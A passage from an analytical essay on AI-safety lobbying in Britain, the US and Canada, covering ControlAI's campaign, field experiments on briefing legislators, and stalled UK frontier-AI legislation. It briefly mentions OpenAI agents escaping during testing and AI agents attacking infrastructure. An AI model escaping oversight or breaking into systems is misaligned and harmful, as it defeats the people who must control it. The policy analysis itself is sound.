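The signatories also have limited power. A law on frontier developers would almost certainly come from Westminster, where the 32 devolved members have no vote. By convention ministers don't publicly oppose government policy, so ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers and peers, who can't pass a bill against the government's wishes. AI companies and their allies went to ministers. The evaluation found at least 530 ministerial meetings with them on AI between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI, though ControlAI also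 briefed the Prime Minister's office. The evaluation also notes that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove undue influence.

The statement commits its signatories to less than the word "extinction" suggests. Read strictly, it states the fact that experts have warned of extinction, without endorsing the warning. It does call superintelligence a threat to security. It also asks the government to keep an existing promise on regulation, but names no bill, regulator or deadline. The evaluation rates the request to sign as demanding because the subject was new and controversial. Zero Hour asked MPs to back a particular bill, which gives colleagues and voters a more specific commitment to hold them to.

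A critic made a similar point in the comments on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a February 2026 LessWrong post that defends ControlAI's approach. The critic counted only 35 MPs among the 112 signatories at the time and searched online for what five of them had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found nothing or remarks on subjects like deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. That month 33 MPs had signed an early day motion calling for limits on chatbots, so perhaps it isn't hard to find 35 who will sign something critical of AI.

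Five MPs are a very small sample, and a backbencher can care about a subject without posting about it. The campaign also had results beyond signatures. Peers held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and supporters of the campaign later proposed amendments. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. Another commenter on the LessWrong post thought that information might be enough to get legislators to sign a vague statement, but that they would need to be persuaded of a whole worldview before they passed a law that cost companies a lot of money. ControlAI's side replied that it wants a series of public acts, each harder and more important than the last.

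### Canada and the United States

In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to the evaluation, and more than 30 now support the campaign there. That is about three supporters for every ten lawmakers briefed, a lower rate than Britain's. The Canadian campaign asks for a ban, which may put some people off, but it is also newer. ControlAI (2026) says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings, at which Miotti and Bourgon testified. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also credits one person at ControlAI with the hearings.

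In the United States, ControlAI staff equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress (3%) and staff from more than 90 congressional offices (about one in six) in about nine months. ControlAI says it has also helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. It publishes how many lawmakers support it in Britain and Canada but not in Congress, so the share of briefed lawmakers who became supporters can't be compared with the share in the United States.

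### How bluntly to speak

Before the campaign began, staff and MPs who saw the draft statement told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. More than 100 parliamentarians later signed a statement containing the word. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* cites this result in criticising other AI safety organisations, which it says avoid the subject of extinction because silence is easier.

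The prediction was plainly wrong, but the argument for speaking less bluntly doesn't depend on it. A warning can win over 125 members and still make others take the group less seriously. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are too polite to call an idea stupid to her face, so she would be unlikely to hear if this had happened. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* objects to opening with extinction. Starting with a different danger needn't be dishonest, provided that the briefer gets to extinction and doesn't play it down. Wasil's experience counts against this approach, though, because he came to wish he had emphasised loss of control more.

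Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that it links to fears of AI catastrophe, argues that people sounded the alarm about existential risk before they had built a broad coalition to turn anxiety and anger into political action. ControlAI helps ordinary people contact their representatives, but it gives up some possible allies to keep its message consistent, because it won't support policies, such as a moratorium on data centres, that don't address extinction.

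García Martínez's own case for bluntness is mostly about honesty. She argues that campaigners who believe AI could kill everyone don't help legislators by hiding that belief, and that a message that changes with the audience soon loses people's trust. The same standard applies to ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes. One commenter on LessWrong called that campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. ControlAI's side denied misleading anyone.

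Calling for a ban carries a further risk, because a member who wants tougher rules may think prohibition extreme or impossible to enforce abroad. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, rejects slowing development down instead, which he says would do nothing about the danger of extinction. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that it did not support the bill. In May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed the milder statement. The two lists may not overlap much, and the letter followed a summer of alarming incidents, but the demand for a ban didn't drive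 away most of ControlAI's potential supporters in Parliament.

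## What field experiments show about informing legislators

ControlAI's count of signatures can't show how many its briefings caused, since some members signed without being briefed. Wasil's account of his meetings in Washington has the same problem.

A field experiment decides at random who receives a briefing. Suppose 200 MPs are willing to meet a campaigner who has time for only 100 of them in the next six months. If she picks the 100 at random, the two groups should be alike on average in their party, their interest in AI and everything else, including things she never thought to ask about. After briefing the first 100, she asks all 200 to sign a statement. If 40 of the briefed MPs sign and 10 of those still waiting do, the briefings caused about 30 of the 40 signatures. If she had chosen whom to see first, she would probably have started with the keenest MPs, and the comparison would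 have overstated the effect of her briefings. Random groups can still differ by luck, so researchers also calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one they found.

### Briefings on veterans' bills

The most direct test of a briefing took place in the lower house of a Southern state, where Zelizer worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a cross-party group of legislators (*Legislating while Learning*, 2018). He randomly picked 4 of 16 pending bills for each of 76 legislators and briefed each legislator one-on-one. He brought a one-page report on each bill's purpose, cost and effect on existing law, and he didn't discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted. He then looked at which bills each legislator cosponsored, which means publicly adding their name to a colleague's bill.

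Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. A gap this large, 5.4 percentage points, would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to 10. The briefings covered 304 pairs of a legislator and a bill, and 41 ended in cosponsorship, compared with about 25 expected at the rate for the other bills. The effect was therefore small in absolute terms, as 76 meetings produced about 16 extra cosponsorships, or roughly one for every five meetings.

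The briefings had about the same effect on bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) as on the rest (5.2). This suggests that the briefings did more than remind legislators that a bill existed, since everyone had heard of the bills that reached the floor by then.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer pointed out in his briefings. The sponsor later corrected it, and 78% of the legislators who hadn't heard about the error cosponsored the bill. Those who had heard about it were 16 points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This is only one bill, and Zelizer singled it out afterwards, but it suggests that legislators were listening to what he told them and not just doing a favour for a friendly intern.

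Briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to cosponsor bills from the same sponsor. They had little effect on legislators who had little in common with the sponsor. The pattern is less clear when Zelizer measures common ground using only the previous year's records, but it fits Wasil's view that his meetings were useful mostly for finding staffers who already cared.

### Staff and outside advocates

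ControlAI's briefers don't work for Parliament, and this may matter a good deal. In 2016 Zelizer repeated his experiment in the same state and added a second messenger, a disabled veteran who had once been an intern there and still campaigned on veterans' issues. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, report that 29 legislators were randomly assigned to the caucus staffer, 24 to the advocate and the rest to neither. Both men gave the same information face to face. The staffer raised support for a bill by about 4 points, while the advocate had no detectable effect.

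The staffer's lead at first appeared to be over 10 points. But two popular bills had by chance come up unusually often in his briefings, and most of the lead disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this.

The experiment is weak evidence that legislators trust staff and distrust campaigners, because it compared only one staffer with one advocate. The staffer in both years was Zelizer himself, a political scientist, and the advocate was a veteran, so the difference may have had as much to do with the two people as with their jobs. Only 24 legislators were assigned to the advocate, so the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

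Camp and colleagues add three experiments from a Northern state, in which lobbyists for colleges emailed around 200 legislators at a time about education funding. The emails had no detectable effect on supportive tweets in any of the three. These are weaker tests, because an email is easy to ignore and hardly anyone tweeted, including no legislators in either group in the last experiment.

Other researchers have had mixed results. According to Camp and colleagues, Yan found in 2020 that a phone call from an interest group didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill. Grose and colleagues found in 2022 that lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner. Neither study found that expertise alone reliably changed legislators' positions.

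If in-house staff are more persuasive, Congress is poorly placed to learn about AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how lobbyists, companies and outside groups have filled the gap left when Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Campaigners might therefore achieve more by helping a trusted committee adviser understand AI than by briefing every member themselves.

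### How support spreads between colleagues

García Martínez thought that ControlAI's early supporters made later meetings easier to get. Zelizer's two experiments offer a way to check whether legislators follow one another. Most legislators in the state Zelizer studied shared an office suite with one or two others, and because he chose the bills at random, some weren't briefed on a bill when their officemate was. He calls it cue-taking when the unbriefed legislator follows the briefed officemate's lead. The table gives the change in cosponsorship, in percentage points, compared with when neither officemate was briefed.

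| Who had the briefing | All bills | Bills that reached the floor | Bills that failed in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislator only | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| An officemate only | 3.5 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Both | 11.8 | 13.9 | 9.5 |

Briefing a legislator's officemate had nearly 80% as much effect on the legislator as briefing the legislator directly. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, writes that for every ten legislators whom a report convinces, eight of their officemates follow. Both effects are uncertain, so their ratio could easily be much higher or lower. But the timing makes it more believable that officemates were following the legislators Zelizer had briefed. The briefed legislators began adding their names around the eighth or ninth week of the session, and their officemates began around the tenth.

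This is good news for a campaign that works by introductions, but the table also shows that officemates influenced each other only on bills that reached the floor. That may be because legislators don't ask for a colleague's advice until they have to decide. ControlAI's statement never comes to a vote, so its signatories may influence their colleagues less than the overall figure implies.

Other studies have found little spread between legislators. Zelizer cites research by Rogowski and Sinclair, who used the random allocation of offices in Congress and found no important influence between neighbours. In the state Zelizer studied, legislators mostly chose their officemates, who tended to be friends from the same party. Influence may therefore depend more on friendship than proximity, in which case an introduction from a member's friend would be more useful than a long list of names.

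### Researchers in congressional offices

The best-known experiment in Congress tested contact that lasted longer than a single briefing. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2019 study, which involved 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers and focused on policy for children and families. In randomly selected offices, the team asked staff what they needed to know, then trained researchers with the right expertise and arranged for them to meet the staff. The other offices received publicly available research material.

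Over the next six months, 23.3% more of the selected offices introduced a bill that used the language of research. They were no more likely than the others to introduce a bill on children and families. So the programme seems to have changed how offices wrote their bills without making them more active. Crowley and colleagues counted both citations of studies and calls for new ones as research language, so a bill could qualify without citing a study.

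Staff in the selected offices also rated research 7% more highly as a way of understanding issues. They didn't value it any more for deciding on policies or for defending them. An increase on one of three measures is weak evidence, especially because the people who ran the programme also asked the questions. The bills are better evidence because they are public records, but the team didn't test whether more of them became law.

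The content of the material may also matter. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) tested versions of a message to state legislators about children's mental health and found that the effects differed by party, so a briefing that works on Democrats may need to be changed for Republicans.

### Voters and donors

Legislators also want to know what their voters think. In 2008 Butler and Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a plan to spend state money on a tax rebate, then gave some legislators the results for their own district. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). ControlAI brings national polling to its briefings, and this experiment suggests that figures for the member's own constituency would be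 more persuasive. But local figures can also lose a member's support if they show that constituents don't care or are opposed.

Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) tested emails in New Hampshire, where a coalition wrote to randomly chosen legislators about a bill to ban smoking in public places. Bergan estimated that the emails had a substantial effect on votes. He and Richard Cole later ran a similar experiment in Michigan, where phone calls from constituents raised legislators' support for a school bullying bill by about 12 points. Emails from ControlAI's British subscribers won few signatures, which seems to conflict with these results. The results may differ because the experiments concerned bills that legislators were going to vote on anyway, whereas ControlAI was asking them to take up a new subject.

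In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get better access to Congress. They worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with members of the group who had donated to campaigns. Each request was randomly assigned to describe these members either as donors or just as constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. Wasil got his meetings without offering money, but mostly with junior staff. AI companies and investors who fund election campaigns can expect to meet more senior people.

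At least one field experiment has also looked at AI policy. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed thousands of American state legislators about AI and recorded whether they followed links to further material. Emails that told a story attracted about as much interest as emails that offered expert information. Campaigners can learn from this how to get a legislator to read something, but following a link is a much smaller step than taking a public stance.

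### What officials thought about AI beforehand

Legislators need less persuading if they already want AI regulated. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys American officials, asked elected members of county, town and township governments whether they agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government". It surveyed 524 of them in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% agreed across the two years and 16% disagreed.

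| Share who agreed | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

CivicPulse drew a new sample each year, so the survey didn't follow the same individuals. But the second sample contained slightly more Republicans than the first, so a change in the mix of parties can't explain the rise. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, although a lot else happened in AI that year.

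Agreeing that government should regulate AI commits an official to very little. The most popular specific policy was stricter data privacy, which 80% supported. The closest to public supervision was regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, which 72% supported. The survey covered effects ranging from surveillance and misinformation to war between great powers, but not loss of control. Local officials also have no power over frontier developers, and more than half said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Hatz and colleagues found that the parties differed more over policies than over the effects they expected from AI, so telling Republicans more about the dangers might not close the gap.

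*What Washington says about AGI* (2026), a study published on LessWrong, used Anthropic's Claude to search for public statements by every member of Congress and an OpenAI model to score them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Only about 20 members, under 4% of Congress, seemed to take AGI seriously, and Claude found no substantial statement on AI at all from 151 others.

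The author checked the quotations used in the post and some of the scores, and warns that the scores are noisy. Some of the evidence is weak. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list because he said AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which plenty of people believe without expecting AGI. About a third of those listed worried mainly about losing a race with China. The study also measures only what members say in public, and some may worry in private without planning to act, like many of the staff Wasil met. So it is likely that more than 20 members worry about very powerful AI but fewer than 20 want to restrain it.

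Legislators who worry about AI don't always support regulating it. *What Washington says about AGI* lists Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, among the members of Congress most concerned about safety and quotes him saying that AI could "destroy the world, literally". But in 2024 he told Politico that being scared of frontier models wasn't enough for him to legislate, and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop.

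### Applying the results to AI risk

Lieu's remark appears in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico report reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The report also describes competing lobbying over AI, which is the biggest difference between AI and the subject of Zelizer's experiments. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state he studied represented veterans' groups, and only one of the 16 bills in his experiments received any votes against it. On AI, a legislator who has heard from ControlAI may hear from IBM the next day. The Republican Jay Obernolte, who led the House task force on AI with Lieu, had months of conversations with IBM and its allies. He told Politico that more of his colleagues had begun to question whether advanced models were dangerous. Nobody can say how much IBM contributed to that change, for the same reason that nobody can say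 how many signatures ControlAI's briefings caused.

The information is also harder to check. Zelizer told legislators what a bill would cost and which law it would change, and they could look this up. A briefing on extinction risk relies on forecasts that experts disagree about, so a sceptical member can reasonably ask for a second opinion. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a famous dispute like Obamacare. But most members know little about AI and many have never taken a position on it, so a briefing could influence them more than it would on a subject they have voted on for years.

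The outcome Zelizer measured, cosponsorship, is the hardest part of the study to generalize from. If briefings had the same effect in the House of Representatives as in Zelizer's state, briefing all 435 members on a bill would add about 23 cosponsors, which could help its sponsor get a hearing. But a bill with many supporters can still stall, as the Kids Online Safety Act did. Zelizer's study couldn't test whether information gets bills passed, because some legislators were briefed on each bill and others weren't.

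To find that out, researchers would have to choose bills at random instead of legislators. Zelizer did this in a third experiment, in which a cross-party group of new legislators discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Discussion increased both cosponsorship and votes, and cosponsorship rose most among legislators from the other party. This is encouraging for anyone seeking support for AI regulation in both parties, and it is a reason to brief members together as well as individually. A law on frontier developers, though, is a single bill with powerful opponents, and researchers cannot randomize whether Congress debates it.

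## Why Britain has no AI safety law yet

British ministers largely decide whether Parliament spends time on a law about frontier developers. Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Labour had a large majority in the Commons, and by convention the Lords don't block a bill that carries out a manifesto promise. Even so, the government had not introduced such a bill by early December 2026.

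### How the promise slipped

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but it listed no such bill for the session. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put the bill off, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the long dispute the Commons and the Lords had just had over a data bill, mainly about AI and copyright. Adding copyright was bound to make an AI bill slower to write and give it more opponents, because copyright affects every musician, publisher and newspaper, and Labour's manifesto had promised rules for only a handful of companies.

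In September 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under this approach, existing regulators check how the businesses they supervise use AI. The financial regulator, for example, would check how banks use it. The word "most" left room for a law on frontier models. But regulating use can't prevent failures that happen before a model has customers, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents during testing. In a LabourList article that December, the Labour MP Alex Sobel blamed the delay in legislating on "competing priorities".

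Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised the government's work on AI. He closed Kyle's old department and moved AISI into a new office that serves the prime minister and cabinet, according to The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*. Narayan kept his job and began attending cabinet. Burnham also set up an AI taskforce, but the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes the taskforce's remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth.

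At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan gave a new reason for not legislating. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

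The claim about data centres holds only while Britain is short of them, and the government is trying to attract more. On copyright, John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners but is not forbidden to train, and one that pays for its data breaks no rule. British copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Most of the frontier models that people in Britain use come from American companies, so even a copyright law without loopholes would not address the main risk.

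### Amendments to the cyber bill

Backbenchers and peers who didn't want to wait tried to add AI powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government did want to pass. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and IT providers. Organisations it covers would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital would have to report it, but the company that made the agent would not.

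In March 2026 Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12), which he had worked on with ControlAI. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The clause would have let a minister order British data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. It would also have defined superintelligence in law, covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the word "and", a system would have to be capable of all three. The Commons evidently didn't adopt the clause, since peers were proposing similar powers again that autumn.

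The Lords version covered AI systems as well as data centres when they posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. Mondaq reports that the Cabinet Office rejected it, telling BBC News that the UK could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing AI elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a British switch alone, but the switch could still be used against an agent attacking hospitals from a data centre in Britain.

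Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, citing the attack on Hugging Face. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience, because the bill covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure. An article on Mondaq reports that the government resisted a single regulator. The government also proposed 64 amendments of its own, including powers to make companies submit technology contracts for security clearance. So ministers were willing to widen the bill a good deal, but not to put frontier developers under supervision.

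### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI regulator in November 2023, and reintroduced it in March 2025 after the first had expired. A bill like his goes no further than the Lords unless it passes second reading in the Commons without debate or opposition, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*.

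Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. He told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", as reported in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The text published as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

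A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a system could do this before it had done it. The draft therefore also targets "precursors", or steps towards superintelligence. It names four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Deliberately working to improve any of them would count as helping to develop superintelligence. The draft also bans automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building other AI systems without a person approving each main stage in advance.

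An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine would be £2 billion, compared with £600 million under the EU's 3% limit.

The Home Secretary, or a public body acting for the Home Secretary, would enforce the law. Inspectors could test a company's models without letting the company watch. If a model's dangerous capabilities were approaching a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop work for up to six months, even if the company had broken no rules. The Home Secretary could renew the order after explaining why to Parliament. This would be one of the strongest powers to halt development that any legislature has considered.

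The draft has serious problems, though. Read literally, it could criminalise someone for training a model to break into clients' networks to find their weak points, since good intentions are no defence. One of its penalties refers to the wrong subsection. It also applies only to activities in Britain, so it would affect Google DeepMind's laboratory in London but not training done wholly in California. Sobel and ControlAI recognise this limit, and the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. A minister could reasonably reject this text and still keep the manifesto's promise with a narrower bill.

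The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, but said it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter asking Burnham to change his mind. Stan lists the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith among them, so support came from both left and right. The government repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

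### Why the bill had so little chance

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. It gives an MP a good audience but no time for the bill's later stages. At the end of each Friday set aside for backbench bills, a clerk reads out the titles of the bills that MPs haven't reached, and a single shout of "Object" is enough to stop a bill.

Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) shows how quickly an objection can delay a bill. MPs objected to a bill on hospice funding, then to one on inflation targets, and both had to wait for another chance on a Friday in September. The Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2024) notes that a bill about roadworks, like many Ten Minute Rule bills, never got a second reading. Its sponsor introduced a similar bill two years later.

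Sobel's bill was due for second reading on Friday 13 November 2026. MPs almost certainly did not pass it that day, because the government opposed it and needed only one person to object. When Downing Street set out its plans for AI safety two weeks later, it did not mention the bill.

### The human rights committee and AISI's legal position

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes MPs and peers, called for a much broader AI law and a single regulator. Sobel chairs this committee too, so its report isn't entirely independent of his campaign, but its members agreed on a more moderate proposal than his bill. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a system in which duties increase with risk and a few uses of AI, such as subliminal manipulation, are illegal.

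The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the laws that could apply to AI mostly take effect once somebody uses a system, which leaves the user responsible instead of the designer. Regulators cannot test a model before its release or stop the release if the risks are unacceptable. The AI Security Institute (AISI) "has no statutory power", according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. A government spokesperson replied that Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world, which would help to develop standards and safeguards. The reply, as quoted in The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026), did not address the missing powers.

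AISI is well funded. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets around $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press (2026). But it can't test a model if the company refuses access, whatever its budget. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in May 2024 a Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and asked the next government to name any that had refused. After Burnham took office, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about this in the Commons. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help to keep people safer.

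A legal right of access would be hard to enforce against a company with no presence in Britain. But most leading developers have British customers, and several have offices in London. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain.

### The business committee's "Guardrails for Growth"

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. SCL, the Society for Computers & Law, summarises the ten gaps that the committee found in Britain's safeguards:

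1. No definition of unacceptable harms, and no risk thresholds
2. No statutory power to get access to models
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. Too little control over training, testing, containment and the use of models inside companies
5. No compulsory, independently checked safety assessment before a company deploys a high-risk system
6. No duty to report incidents and near misses
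7. No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment
8. Too few safeguards for models whose release nobody can reverse
9. Inadequate rules on liability and compensation
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

The eighth gap concerns models that anyone can download. Once thousands of people have copies, a recall order to the developer can't get them back, so any effective check has to come before release.

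The committee would have ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide how much risk society should accept. AISI would give them technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce their decisions. The regulator could require companies to have their safety claims independently verified, pause risky training and tests, block a release, and suspend a service already in use. Unlike Sobel's bill, the committee's plan would let a company build a more powerful model if it could show that the risks were under control.

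If the regulator were separate from AISI, companies might speak more openly to AISI because it couldn't punish them, and AISI could keep working with developers as it does now. But the regulator would need enough technical staff to question AISI's findings, and few people have the necessary skills. Companies might also become as guarded with AISI as with the regulator if AISI's evidence could trigger an order to halt.

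By the usual two-month convention, the government's reply is due in January 2027.

### Burnham's proposals of 30 November

Burnham himself argued for urgency before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs, on 30 November. He quoted a letter from AISI, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. AISI also warned in the letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

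Burnham proposed four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should benefit the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles in 2027, when Britain chairs the group.

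10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the plans, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the date of the summit.

| Announcement | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|
| Four guardrails | Nobody, since they are principles for international talks |
| AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham will chair | Only ministers and their departments |
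| Request that companies be transparent and work with AISI | Nobody, since companies can refuse |
| International standards, which AISI will publish before the next G20 meeting in Miami | Nobody, unless a law or agreement adopts them |
| Manchester Compact, planned for the summit of 27–28 November 2027 | Governments, but only politically if it takes the usual form of a G20 declaration |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and IT providers, once it is law |

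The cyber bill is the only item that would create legal duties for companies, and it isn't aimed at AI developers. It might not have covered the attack Burnham used to show the danger, a November cyberattack, apparently carried out with AI tools, that forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The government promised only to amend the bill to require a review of whether it should cover government services.

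Britain could require incident reports and independent checks under its own law without waiting for the G20. A halt to development depends more on an international agreement, because a company could otherwise move its work abroad. The business committee warned that the search for an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. It also wanted the government to publish its aims for the G20 presidency within three months, with named ministers and deadlines. Burnham's safeguards meet part of that request.

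### What holds ministers back

Sobel, Holmes and the peers made no progress because ministers control the parliamentary timetable. That control doesn't explain why ministers haven't acted themselves, since they have the majority to pass a narrow bill in a single session and have found time for the cyber bill.

They may fear that regulation would slow growth. The business committee thinks good safeguards would help growth by giving smaller businesses the confidence to use AI, which it calculates could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That argument is plausible for a firm choosing software, but less so for a frontier developer deciding where to put its next laboratory. But a law covering only a handful of developers would impose few direct costs on other British businesses.

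Most of those developers are American, so a bill would also affect relations with Washington. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, expected Burnham to have trouble balancing domestic priorities against a harsher international climate. The Guardian's account of the first delay is the best evidence that relations with Washington mattered, though it concerns Starmer's government. Trump still dismisses international guardrails. Burnham publicly contradicted him in November, but a speech is much less likely to provoke retaliation than a law that could fine American companies.

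AISI depends on developers' consent for access, which gives ministers another reason for caution. If they threatened developers with a tough law, the developers could stop cooperating while Parliament was still debating it, and the government would lose some of its best information when it needed it. A bill could reduce this risk by giving AISI a right of access as soon as it became law, before the rest of the system was ready.

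AI companies also have far better access to ministers than campaigners do. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with companies and their allies over about a year, compared with roughly one with ControlAI. The company and ally meetings average about ten a week.

The figures compare a whole industry with one campaign group, so they don't show how often ministers met the industry's critics in general. Britain has around 120 ministers, so the average was four or five meetings each over the year. Some of the meetings may have been about investment or public services rather than regulation. The number of meetings is good evidence that companies had many chances to make their case, but weak evidence that they stopped the bill.

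The government has other ties to the companies. It signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, became an adviser to the company. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs wrote in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that there was no suggestion he had made any decision in office in expectation of the role.

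## California's vetoed bill and the law that followed

California's legislature got further than Westminster. It passed two bills on frontier AI developers in two years, both written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so California can enforce a law against them more easily than Britain could.

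### What SB 1047 would have required

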